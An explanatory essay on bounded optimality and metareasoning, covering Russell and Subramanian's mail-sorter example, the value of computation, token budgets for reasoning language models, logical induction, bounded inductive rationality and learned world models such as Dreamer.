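Perfect rationality maximises the same sum over all functions from past percepts to actions, whether or not any program can produce the actions in time. Russell and Subramanian call a function *feasible* for a machine if some program running on that machine outputs every action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires the right output eventually.

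Since the set of programs is finite, a best one always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given population of opponents.

### Why the choice is between programs

Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that the question of which *action* is best for an agent with limited time has no answer, since it amounts to asking what to do if one cannot calculate what to do.

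Limits on computing matter little when an agent is judged on a single decision. For any chess position, a tiny program that contains only the best move can play it instantly, but that program is useless in the next position. No 8-megabyte program can store the best move for every position, so over many games the best program has to divide its memory and time between stored moves and calculation. It will sometimes play a bad move, but this isn't a defect if every change that would prevent the mistake would do more harm in other positions.

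Comparing programs also avoids the regress in type II rationality, because the time a program spends deciding how long to think lowers its score like any other delay.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian chose a simple machine, a mail sorter, so that they could find a best program and prove that it is best. The sorter reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next. The sorter has several neural networks that can read a postcode, each with a run time and a quality, which is the probability that it reads the code correctly. A program is a list of networks to run in order. At the deadline, the sorter uses the reading from the highest-quality network that has finished.

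If the deadline is known, the best program is the most accurate single network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs an amount $c$, it is the single network with the highest quality minus $c$ times its run time. Lists become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, an unread letter earns nothing, and there are three networks:

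| Network | Run time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.3 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The medium network alone finishes in time half the time, so it earns $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ on average. The slow one earns $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. If the sorter runs the fast network and then the medium one, it has the fast answer from second 2 to second 7 and the medium answer after that, for a total of $0.5\times0.3+0.3\times0.5=0.30$. (Russell and Subramanian's own example gives the fast network a quality of 0.2. The list then only ties with the medium network, at 0.25.)

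They also simulated a sorter with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. At least one of the best lists always runs its networks in order of increasing quality, so the search can be limited to lists in that order, but there are still $2^{40}$ of them, about 1.1 trillion. An algorithm that builds the best long lists out of the best shorter ones needs around 1.3 million steps. At the most profitable speed, about six letters a minute, the best list earned about 7 per cent more than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

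The proof covers only lists of the available networks, not every program the hardware could run. Russell and Subramanian suppose that a learning algorithm supplies the networks. If each network is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for its run time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most $\epsilon_q$, the sorter loses at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. The learning happens outside the sorter, so the computation it uses does not count against the score.

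### Ignoring constant factors

An exact optimum is fragile, because a slightly faster chip may change which list is best. The theory of algorithms avoids this problem by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V^{*}(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(l',M,n)\qquad\text{for every program }l'\text{ and all }n>n_0 .$$

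Here $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, and $V^{*}$ is the lowest value the program earns in any environment of complexity $n$. In sufficiently complex environments, the program on the faster machine has a worst-case value at least as high as that of any rival on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of granting extra time because the environment keeps changing while the program computes, and because these programs determine when they stop. The larger $k$ is, the weaker the standard. A sorting program that needs a computer a million times faster to match its rivals still satisfies it, but would be impractical.

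Allowing a constant factor makes it possible to build one program that copes with any deadline. Suppose the designer has a good method for every fixed amount of time but doesn't know how much time there will be. The agent can run the method for 1 unit of time, then start again with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and keep the result of the last finished run. If an interruption comes at time $T$, after the run of $2^j$ units but before the end of the next one, then

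$$T<1+2+4+\dots+2^{j+1}=2^{j+2}-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2^{j}>\frac{T}{4}.$$

For example, an interruption at time 100 comes after the runs of 1 to 32 units, which end at time 63, and during the run of 64. The last finished run had 32 units, about a third of the elapsed time. The worst moment to interrupt the run of 64 is just before it ends at time 127, when the share is about a quarter. So on a machine four times faster, the last finished run has had at least as much computing as a method that knew the deadline could have used on the original machine. Doubling is the constant growth rate that needs the smallest speedup. If each run were three times or one and a half times as long as the one before, the machine would have to be 4.5 times faster.

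A warehouse robot could plan its route this way while waiting for a lift that may come at any moment, stopping when the lift arrives. If there is only a penalty for taking time, nothing interrupts the agent, so the designer has to specify how good a result must be before it stops. Russell and Subramanian call this threshold an aspiration level, as Simon did. To set it, the designer has to know how good a result the best program would reach under that penalty.

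### Tasks that need more time

Some tasks need more computation than a constant-factor speedup can supply. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* for policies that are Turing machines, which read the state as a string of $n$ bits and choose one of two actions. Their *policy hierarchy theorem* concerns two time limits, $g(n)$ and $t(n)$, where $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$ (for example, $g(n) = n^2$ and $t(n) = n^3$). For any such pair, some MDP has an optimal policy that runs in time proportional to $t(n)$, while every policy limited to $g(n)$ steps earns arbitrarily less reward.

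The result follows from the *time hierarchy theorem*, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. The theorem states that machines with sufficiently more time can answer some yes-or-no questions that machines with less time cannot. The proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. Each state contains the text of a program, followed by padding, and the correct action is the opposite of what that program would do in that state. A policy with enough time can simulate the program and do the opposite. A faster policy fails in states that contain its own program, because the correct action there is the one it does not take. The padding makes the state long enough for the slower policy to finish its simulation. Ghugare and colleagues turn this into an MDP with one-step episodes, where the reward is 0 for the correct action and $-R$ for the wrong one.

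A policy rarely receives its own program text as input. If programs can have up to 1,000 bits, the probability is about $2^{-1001}$ per episode. The loss is unbounded only because the penalty $R$ is unbounded. The theorem proves that there are tasks on which clever design cannot make up for a lack of time, but not that such tasks are common.

A related theorem in the same paper applies more directly to learning. It describes tasks where a fast policy can perform perfectly throughout training, because there are finitely many training tasks and it can in effect memorise the answers, but then fails on infinitely many longer tasks.

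Ghugare and colleagues tested how much extra computing time helps, using a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Repeating the block more times adds computation without adding parameters, the numbers that training sets. Of the 31 tasks, four involved moving boxes on a grid, two were versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and 25 were control tasks that agents learned from fixed data sets. Going from one repetition to ten raised performance up to tenfold on the harder box and manipulation tasks. On the puzzles, performance often peaked at five repetitions, and in navigation the gains were small.

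Two other designs were also tested on the six puzzle tasks. One was a *residual network*, a deep network with separate parameters for each layer and about five times as many in total. The other was an ordinary network that had about as many parameters as the repeated block but did less computing. The table shows the percentage of training tasks solved at the end of training.

| Task | Repeated block | Residual network | Ordinary network |
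|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moved between quadrants | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Three boxes, moved between quadrants | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.5 |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3 by 3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

On tasks longer than those in training, the repeated block beat the residual network in four cases out of six, even though the residual network used about twice as much computing. When the researchers repeated a residual block instead, the extra computing did not bring the same benefit. So the better evidence that computing time matters comes from running one design with different numbers of repetitions. The comparison between designs shows that extra time helps little when a program cannot use it well.

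Most of the benefit of the extra computing seems to come from the better policies that the network can represent, rather than from the agent collecting better data. Ghugare and colleagues tested this by training an agent with five repetitions on data that an agent with one repetition had collected. The agent with five repetitions performed far better than the one that had collected the data.

### Limits on memory

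Memory is a separate limit. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the state. The state includes everything that can change in the agent, such as its memory and learned parameters. The agent's *size* is the number of states, so $n$ bits of memory give a size of $2^n$. This definition does not limit how long an update takes, so it complements Ghugare and colleagues' limit on time.

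Abel and colleagues use size to define when an agent has finished learning. At each time, they count the states in the smallest agent that would behave exactly as the original will from then on. This number never rises, and the agent's behaviour has *converged* when the number stops falling. For example, a robot might keep a count from 0 to 99 for each of four chargers to learn which is quickest. The counts have 100 million combinations, but once the robot always goes to the same charger, an agent with a single state could replace it.

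They define convergence in performance separately. An agent may return to the same internal state with a different expected performance, because something it has forgotten has changed. The *distortion* is the largest such difference, and performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. Behaviour and performance can converge at different times. Neither kind of convergence implies that the agent performs well, since a robot that settles on the slowest charger also converges. A bounded-optimal agent may also have no fixed behaviour worth settling on. Russell and Subramanian anticipated the big world hypothesis by expecting that an agent whose program is too small for its environment would have to keep rewriting the program as parts of it became obsolete.

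### Finding the best program

A best program always exists, but finding it may be far harder than finding the best action. An 8-megabyte computer can hold too many different programs to try them all. Without limits on running time, it may even be impossible to tell whether one program is better than another. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that the search becomes computable if one limits the number of proposed programs, the time to generate each one and the time to test it. The search then always stops, and any program it returns scores better than the current one. It may still miss better programs that were not proposed or that needed longer tests to show they were better.

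Designers can use a long search because they run it only once. The mail sorter handles six letters a minute, or more than 3 million a year, so the 1.3 million steps that find its best list come to less than one step per letter over a year. AIXI*tl*, by contrast, repeats its search in every cycle. An agent that has to write its own programs as it learns must do at least some of the search itself. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people as learners of this kind, with one limit on the length of the programs they retain and another on the search that finds them. The programs such a learner ends up with depend on which ones its search can reach.

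The best program also depends on the environments the designer assumed. In the three-network example, the best list earns 0.30 if letters arrive at random within 10 seconds. If every letter arrives after exactly 6 seconds, the list still earns 0.30, because its medium network would finish at second 7. The medium network alone would earn 0.50. This is a serious difficulty for a general-purpose agent, because its designer did not foresee the environments and has no obvious probabilities $p(E)$ to use. Solomonoff's weights would supply them, and a best program for the machine would still exist. But nobody could compute the exact values needed to identify it, and the result would depend on the choice of universal computer, as it does for AIXI.

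The machine is also not always fixed. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of the limits on thinking, so those limits become part of what the agent optimises. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes this by separating a fixed system (the hardware) from the agent's changing store of programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished computations. It measures how much additional input the agent needs to reach a required performance within a given amount of work. An agent that has already stored a lot may need very little.

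### Is training a network already such a search?

A neural network with a fixed design fits the definition of bounded optimality rather well. The design is the machine and the parameters are the program. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward over a set of environments. Every setting of the parameters takes the same time to run, so none can be too slow for the hardware. On this view, people who train agents have already been searching for bounded-optimal programs.

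The view is right about the aim but overstates the result. If a simulator pauses while the network computes, the reward doesn't reflect the effects of delay, so training finds parameters suited to a world that pauses in the same way. Training also searches only within the chosen design. Russell and Subramanian similarly criticized work on satisficing for calculating the best aspiration levels without varying the agent's structure. A real mail sorter of the time used a single network on a chip, and training could not have turned that network into a list.

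Even for a single design, training can end far from the best parameters. The residual network solved only 0.3 per cent of the larger Lights Out tasks it had trained on, and the experiment does not show whether no good parameters existed for this design or training failed to find them. If the network had solved all of these tasks, Ghugare and colleagues' theorem on longer tasks would still allow it to fail on tasks outside its training.

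### Should a designer start from the ideal?

In both AIXI and bounded optimality, an agent's value is its expected utility over a weighted set of environments. The two approaches differ on whether a designer should start with an agent that has unlimited computation and then approximate it with limited computation.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought researchers should work out what a machine could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian grant that he was probably right for the field's early years. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power lets researchers separate problems caused by missing information from those caused by limited computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's optimality is also the basis of the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's value in all computable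 environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Bounded optimality, by comparison, gives a designer little idea of what the best program looks like.

Russell and Subramanian believe that programs designed to be right given unlimited time may be poor starting points, though they admit they have not proved this. A program $10^{50}$ times too slow is still $10^{44}$ times too slow after a millionfold improvement. Russell later called the objective of perfect rationality a "nonstarter", since nobody can maximise utility even in chess.

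The best limited agent may also have parts that the ideal agent does not need. With unlimited time, a mail sorter would run only its most accurate network. Simplifying that design to save time would give a single faster network, but the best time-limited program runs crude networks first as a precaution. Limits can even reverse the best behaviour. If two unlimited players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. But Abraham Neyman showed in a 1985 paper that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

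These examples prove that scaling down the ideal can miss the best program, but not that it usually misses by much. In the mail sorter the difference was about 7 per cent, and MC-AIXI-CTW, which starts from the ideal, learned several small games. It seems reasonable to let the ideal define what a program should achieve and to leave open how the program works. Copying Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions, for example, could mislead a designer. As *From Grind to Grasp* points out, an environment with a short description can take extensive computation to predict, so a limited agent may be unable to use the simplest hypothesis.

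## How should an agent treat computations it has not finished?

A limited agent often has to act before its calculations are complete, so it needs some idea of how they might turn out. It also needs that idea to decide whether a calculation is worth finishing.

### The value of a computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations as actions with benefits and drawbacks. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their central definition, that the *value of a computation* is how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and take the action that currently looks best.

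Suppose a chess program knows that move A is worth 10, while move B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so without further calculation the program plays A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it plays A in one case and B in the other, for an average of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 14=12.$$

The calculation raises the expected value by 2, so it is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 2. If B could not be worth more than 10, the calculation would be worth nothing, because no result would justify changing the program's move.

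The value of examining B also depends on what A is worth. If A were worth 9, examining B would raise the expected value by 2.5. The gain would be 1 if A were worth 6, and zero if A were worth 14 or more. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar example to show that an agent cannot always find the best next computation by scoring each option separately.

### Why looking one computation ahead stops too early

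A single computation is rarely enough to make a decision, so Hay and colleagues model deliberation as an MDP whose states are the results obtained so far. At each step the agent either runs another computation, which reduces its utility by $c$, or stops and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the final choice minus $c$ times the expected number of computations.

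The best policy can be hard to find, so Russell and Wefald used a *myopic* rule, which assumes that the agent will perform at most one more computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that it overlooks improvements from later thinking.

In an example adapted from Hay and colleagues, the warehouse robot can take one of two routes. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The robot can simulate the second route, but each simulation reduces its deliveries by 0.005. If $d$ more simulations succeed than fail, the odds that the second route succeeds two thirds of the time are $2^{d}$ to 1.

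After one simulated success, the second route has a 5/9 chance of succeeding. Another simulation would change that to 0.6 or 0.5. Even at 0.5 the robot would have no reason to switch to the first route, so the myopic rule stops. But two failures in a row would make switching worthwhile. With this penalty for each simulation, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

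| Rule | Average number of simulations | Chance of success | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Myopic | 1 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Best policy | 3.6 | 0.550 | 0.532 |

The best policy has no maximum number of simulations. Whenever the counts are level, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3). About once in 650 decisions, the robot runs a seventeenth simulation. By then it has used up more than the 0.083 that knowing the true success rate would have been worth at the start. Continuing is still rational, because the robot cannot recover what it has used and faces the same choice as at the beginning.

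Hay and colleagues prove that the *average* number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, about 17 here. For some other starting beliefs, the number of computations also has an absolute limit. For example, if every success rate between 0 and 1 were equally likely for the second route, the robot would never need more than 47 simulations.

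They also prove that the myopic rule never performs another computation when the best policy would stop. Their *blinkered* rule looks further ahead, considering any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the myopic rule and the other rules they tested.

This work also reveals a flaw in the search that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. The search chooses which action to simulate with a rule from bandit theory, which models a gambler who loses money on each try of a bad slot machine. Simulating a bad action takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the rule simulates unpromising actions too rarely. The rule also does not determine when to stop simulating.

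Hay and colleagues tested an alternative in Pachi, a program that plays the board game Go. They used estimates of the value of information to choose which first moves to simulate and when to stop, and let the program save unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the original search. They chose the stopping threshold by trying different values in the same kind of match, so the figure may be slightly too high.

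### Who decides how long to decide?

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, which brings back the regress in type II rationality. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes this regress as choosing a process for choosing a process.

Perfect metareasoning would not be a good solution even if an agent could carry it out. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that already reasons well would probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer. But a small amount of metareasoning can be better than either extreme.

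A rule that takes little computation to follow can end the regress if it comes from the designer or from training. The robot's best policy takes some algebra to find, but following it only requires keeping one count and stopping when it reaches two in either direction. Russell and Wefald similarly worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance so that a program could quickly estimate the effect of each computation, as Russell and Subramanian explain.

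In the conference version of *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a method for learning such rules. The learned rules were nearly optimal on three kinds of problem: when to stop computing, how to divide computation between options, and how to plan. In an emergency-management scenario, the method was still useful after they counted the time spent on metareasoning. Learning a rule, like searching for the mail sorter's best list, is worthwhile only over many decisions.

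### Language models that learn how long to reason

This problem now arises on a large scale in language models. They produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and many write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of running such models on its tests. Higher reasoning settings often increased this cost but improved accuracy only slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, reasoning made up 76.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's cost at its "high" setting and 85.5 per cent at the next setting up.

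One remedy is to include the value of computation in the model's training. C. Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024, in work that *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, their reward for a chain of reasoning $z$ is

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z).$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. The last term subtracts a penalty of $\gamma$ for each of the $\ell(z)$ tokens. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.001 and the chain has 300 tokens, so the penalty is 0.3. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ and the reward is about 1.09. If the question is easy and the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, the benefit is about 0.04 and the reward is about $-0.26$, so the model would have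 done better to answer at once.

Calculating this reward requires the correct answer, which is available during training but not afterwards. The trained model therefore has to recognise from the question how much reasoning will help. Models trained this way wrote longer reasoning chains for harder problems.

A model may also have to divide a fixed number of tokens among several problems. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and decide whether to attempt it. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to spread a strict token budget over a series of problems. Scores improved in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. The largest gain, in mathematics, was 417 per cent over the best competing method with the same underlying model. A relative gain this large is easiest to achieve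 when the competing method scores very low, which may happen if it uses the whole budget on the first few problems.

Other researchers leave the reasoning to the model and add a separate controller. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, and its controller can continue, redirect or end the model's reasoning. The controller in *CoT2-Meta* (2026) was more accurate than all the methods it was compared with under the same limit on computation, and it used fewer tokens than two methods that search through a tree of possible arguments.

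Better control can also lead an agent to reason more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave AI agents an explicit step for deciding what work to do next. This improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. But agents with this step also used more of their budget, while ordinary agents often stopped improving as their budgets grew. Some of the benefit therefore came from additional computation that the ordinary agents had been unable to use well.

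These experiments support the idea that an agent can learn to control its own reasoning with a rule that takes little computation. They don't show that models have such a rule without special training, and *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

### Betting on a digit of pi

The chess program gave probabilities to the possible results of a calculation. Strictly speaking, probability theory doesn't allow this, because the value of move B follows from the rules of chess and the position on the board, both of which the program knows.

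Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The laws of probability require $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other statement, including $1+1=2$. An agent with coherent probabilities must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that $1+1=2$. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires a probability of zero. A coherent agent therefore cannot give the statement a probability of 10 per cent before computing the digit, though most people would consider that sensible. Treating an agent as coherent thus means assuming *logical omniscience*, which is that the agent knows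 everything that follows from what it knows.

Metareasoning requires probabilities for results the agent has not yet computed, which this assumption rules out. I. J. Good called estimates from unfinished calculations *dynamic probabilities*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that they cannot obey the standard probability axioms, yet many theories of bounded rationality still treat them as ordinary probabilities.

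The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways an agent might assign probabilities to the results of computations it has not finished. In 1983 Good suggested that an agent that has not computed a digit could imagine an accomplice who knows it, and be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia objects that this changes the subject. Another approach is to treat anything as possible until the agent finds it inconsistent with its information. This is more promising because it accounts for what the agent has worked out so far, but it doesn't determine how probable each remaining possibility should be.

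### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this question by weakening a standard argument for coherence. If an agent buys and sells bets at prices set by its probabilities, and those probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money overall. But the bookmaker may need to know a logical fact that the agent does not, so only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no strategy with limited computing time can make unlimited money from the agent.

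"Logical Induction" models an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Every day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence of a formal language. The share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

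A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The value of its shares depends on which sentences are true, which may still be unknown, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that simple logic has not yet ruled out, given the published theorems. A trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to how much it can ever lose under these labellings but no limit to how much it can gain. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits the market.

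For example, suppose the price of "$1+1=2$" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the criterion.

The size of a trade must also vary continuously with the price, to avoid paradoxes. One such paradox comes from the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and therefore too cheap, and at any other price it is false and too expensive. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. If the trader has to switch gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price along the way. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by sometimes answering at random.

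Many properties of good reasoning follow from this criterion. For example, the price of each sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices are also coherent probabilities.

A simpler program could satisfy some of these requirements by giving a sentence a high price only after finding its proof. Logical induction can give it a high price much sooner. Suppose that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input $n$, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on a particular $n$ proves the statement for that input, but may take far longer than $n$ days. The price of that statement on day $n$ must still approach 1 dollar as $n$ grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy these statements cheaply and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare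 this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

The criterion also answers Savage's question about pi. If no efficient method can predict the remote digits, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows, so the agent can bet on a remote digit without computing it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It combines traders from a list of all efficient traders into one fund, adding more each day. The fund gives trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so it can never lose more than 2 dollars. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing that day, and these become the agent's beliefs. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund could too, but the prices prevent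 this.

The weights help explain why the algorithm is impractical. The fiftieth trader has a weight below $2^{-50}$, so it would have to win over $10^{15}$ dollars to add a single dollar to the fund's gains. The agent's prices can therefore go an extremely long time without reflecting a pattern that this trader has detected.

A better algorithm might learn faster, but no logical inductor can come with a computable schedule for when its beliefs will be accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, a day after which the theorem's price would always stay above that threshold. One could then determine whether any given sentence was a theorem by watching its price after those days, but no program can determine this for every sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also gives no useful estimates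 of how much computation a particular task will need.

The algorithm also does not determine what an agent should think about. It assigns prices to sentences without regard to which ones matter for a decision, so it cannot determine whether the chess program should continue examining move B.

### From beliefs to choices

An agent could try to use a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected utility. But it would then need to know what would happen if it took an action it will not take, which is the difficulty the agent with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills ran into. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this difficulty by using only the rewards of actions the agent actually takes.

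Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option and promises a certain reward for each decision. They call the agent *boundedly rational* if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

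An agent that meets these conditions bets sensibly on the digits of pi. Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can either take a sure amount $x_t$ or bet on the binary digit of pi at position $2^t$, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises $x_t$. Following it always yields $x_t$, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$.

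Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so tests will not discredit the hypothesis. The agent's estimates must therefore also be at least 0.49 eventually, and the same reasoning applies to any promise below 0.5. Since its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, the agent has to earn the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5 on average. In all but a vanishing share of rounds, it must therefore bet when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and take the sure amount when $x_t$ is above 0.5.

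The theory also handles environments that predict the agent's choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 for certain, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew everything about its own program could not choose optimally, because whichever option it chose, the other would be better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to choose the first option, since the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

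In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate. But they can also settle into almost any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself, so the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

To build an agent of this kind, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that repeatedly promises more reward than it earns runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so that it can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable under mild conditions.

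The theory has two serious limits. One is that the agent considers only the immediate reward for its current decision and ignores the consequences for later ones. A delivery robot of this kind would have no reason to recharge its battery if recharging earned no immediate reward.

The other is that the guarantees apply only in the limit. An agent could choose at random for its first million decisions and still meet both conditions. Similarly, changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days still yields a logical inductor.

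The auction does somewhat better than this on one of the two conditions. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, so over 1,000 rounds it averages at most about 0.012 per round. But a good hypothesis may take much longer to win the auction. Suppose hypothesis 1 always earns the 0.5 it promises, while hypothesis 10 could earn 0.6 every time. Hypothesis 10 cannot outbid hypothesis 1 until it has saved more than 0.5 from its allowance, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds.

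A different allowance could shorten this wait. But the total allowance is finite in every round, so infinitely many hypotheses will always have too little allowance to compete. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this trade-off because bounded-optimal agents are hard to design. By settling for good behaviour in the limit, they can construct their agent for very general sets of hypotheses. A designer who needs good decisions within a robot's lifetime would have to put useful hypotheses near the top of the list. The order of the list matters much as the choice of universal computer does for AIXI, and the theory gives no guidance on how to choose it.

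## How well does it work to predict whole observations, states or trajectories?

Logical inductors and auctions among hypotheses start from an ordered list of candidates. Most people who build agents instead train a neural network on recorded experience and hope that it learns what matters. The result is a *world model*, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, so the designer must first choose what it should predict. The main options are the next observation, a learned description of the next state, and the whole course of events. These targets are convenient because the recordings contain the right answers, but it is less clear whether they also lead to good decisions.

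### Three training targets

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed the Dreamer agents since 2019. The earlier versions compress each observation $o_t$ into an internal state $z_t$ and learn to reconstruct the observation from it. In simplified form, their loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{obs}}=-\log p(o_t\mid z_t)-\log p(r_t\mid z_t)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_t,o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_t)\big].$$

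The first two terms are large if $z_t$ does not contain enough to reconstruct the image and the reward. The last term compares the internal state after the image arrives ($q$) with the network's earlier forecast of it ($p$). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Once the forecasts are good, the agent can practise inside the model without new images.

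Dreamer 4 (2025) uses two networks. One compresses and reconstructs video frames, and the other predicts the next compressed frame by removing noise. The agent learned from recordings alone to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in only a small share of its attempts.

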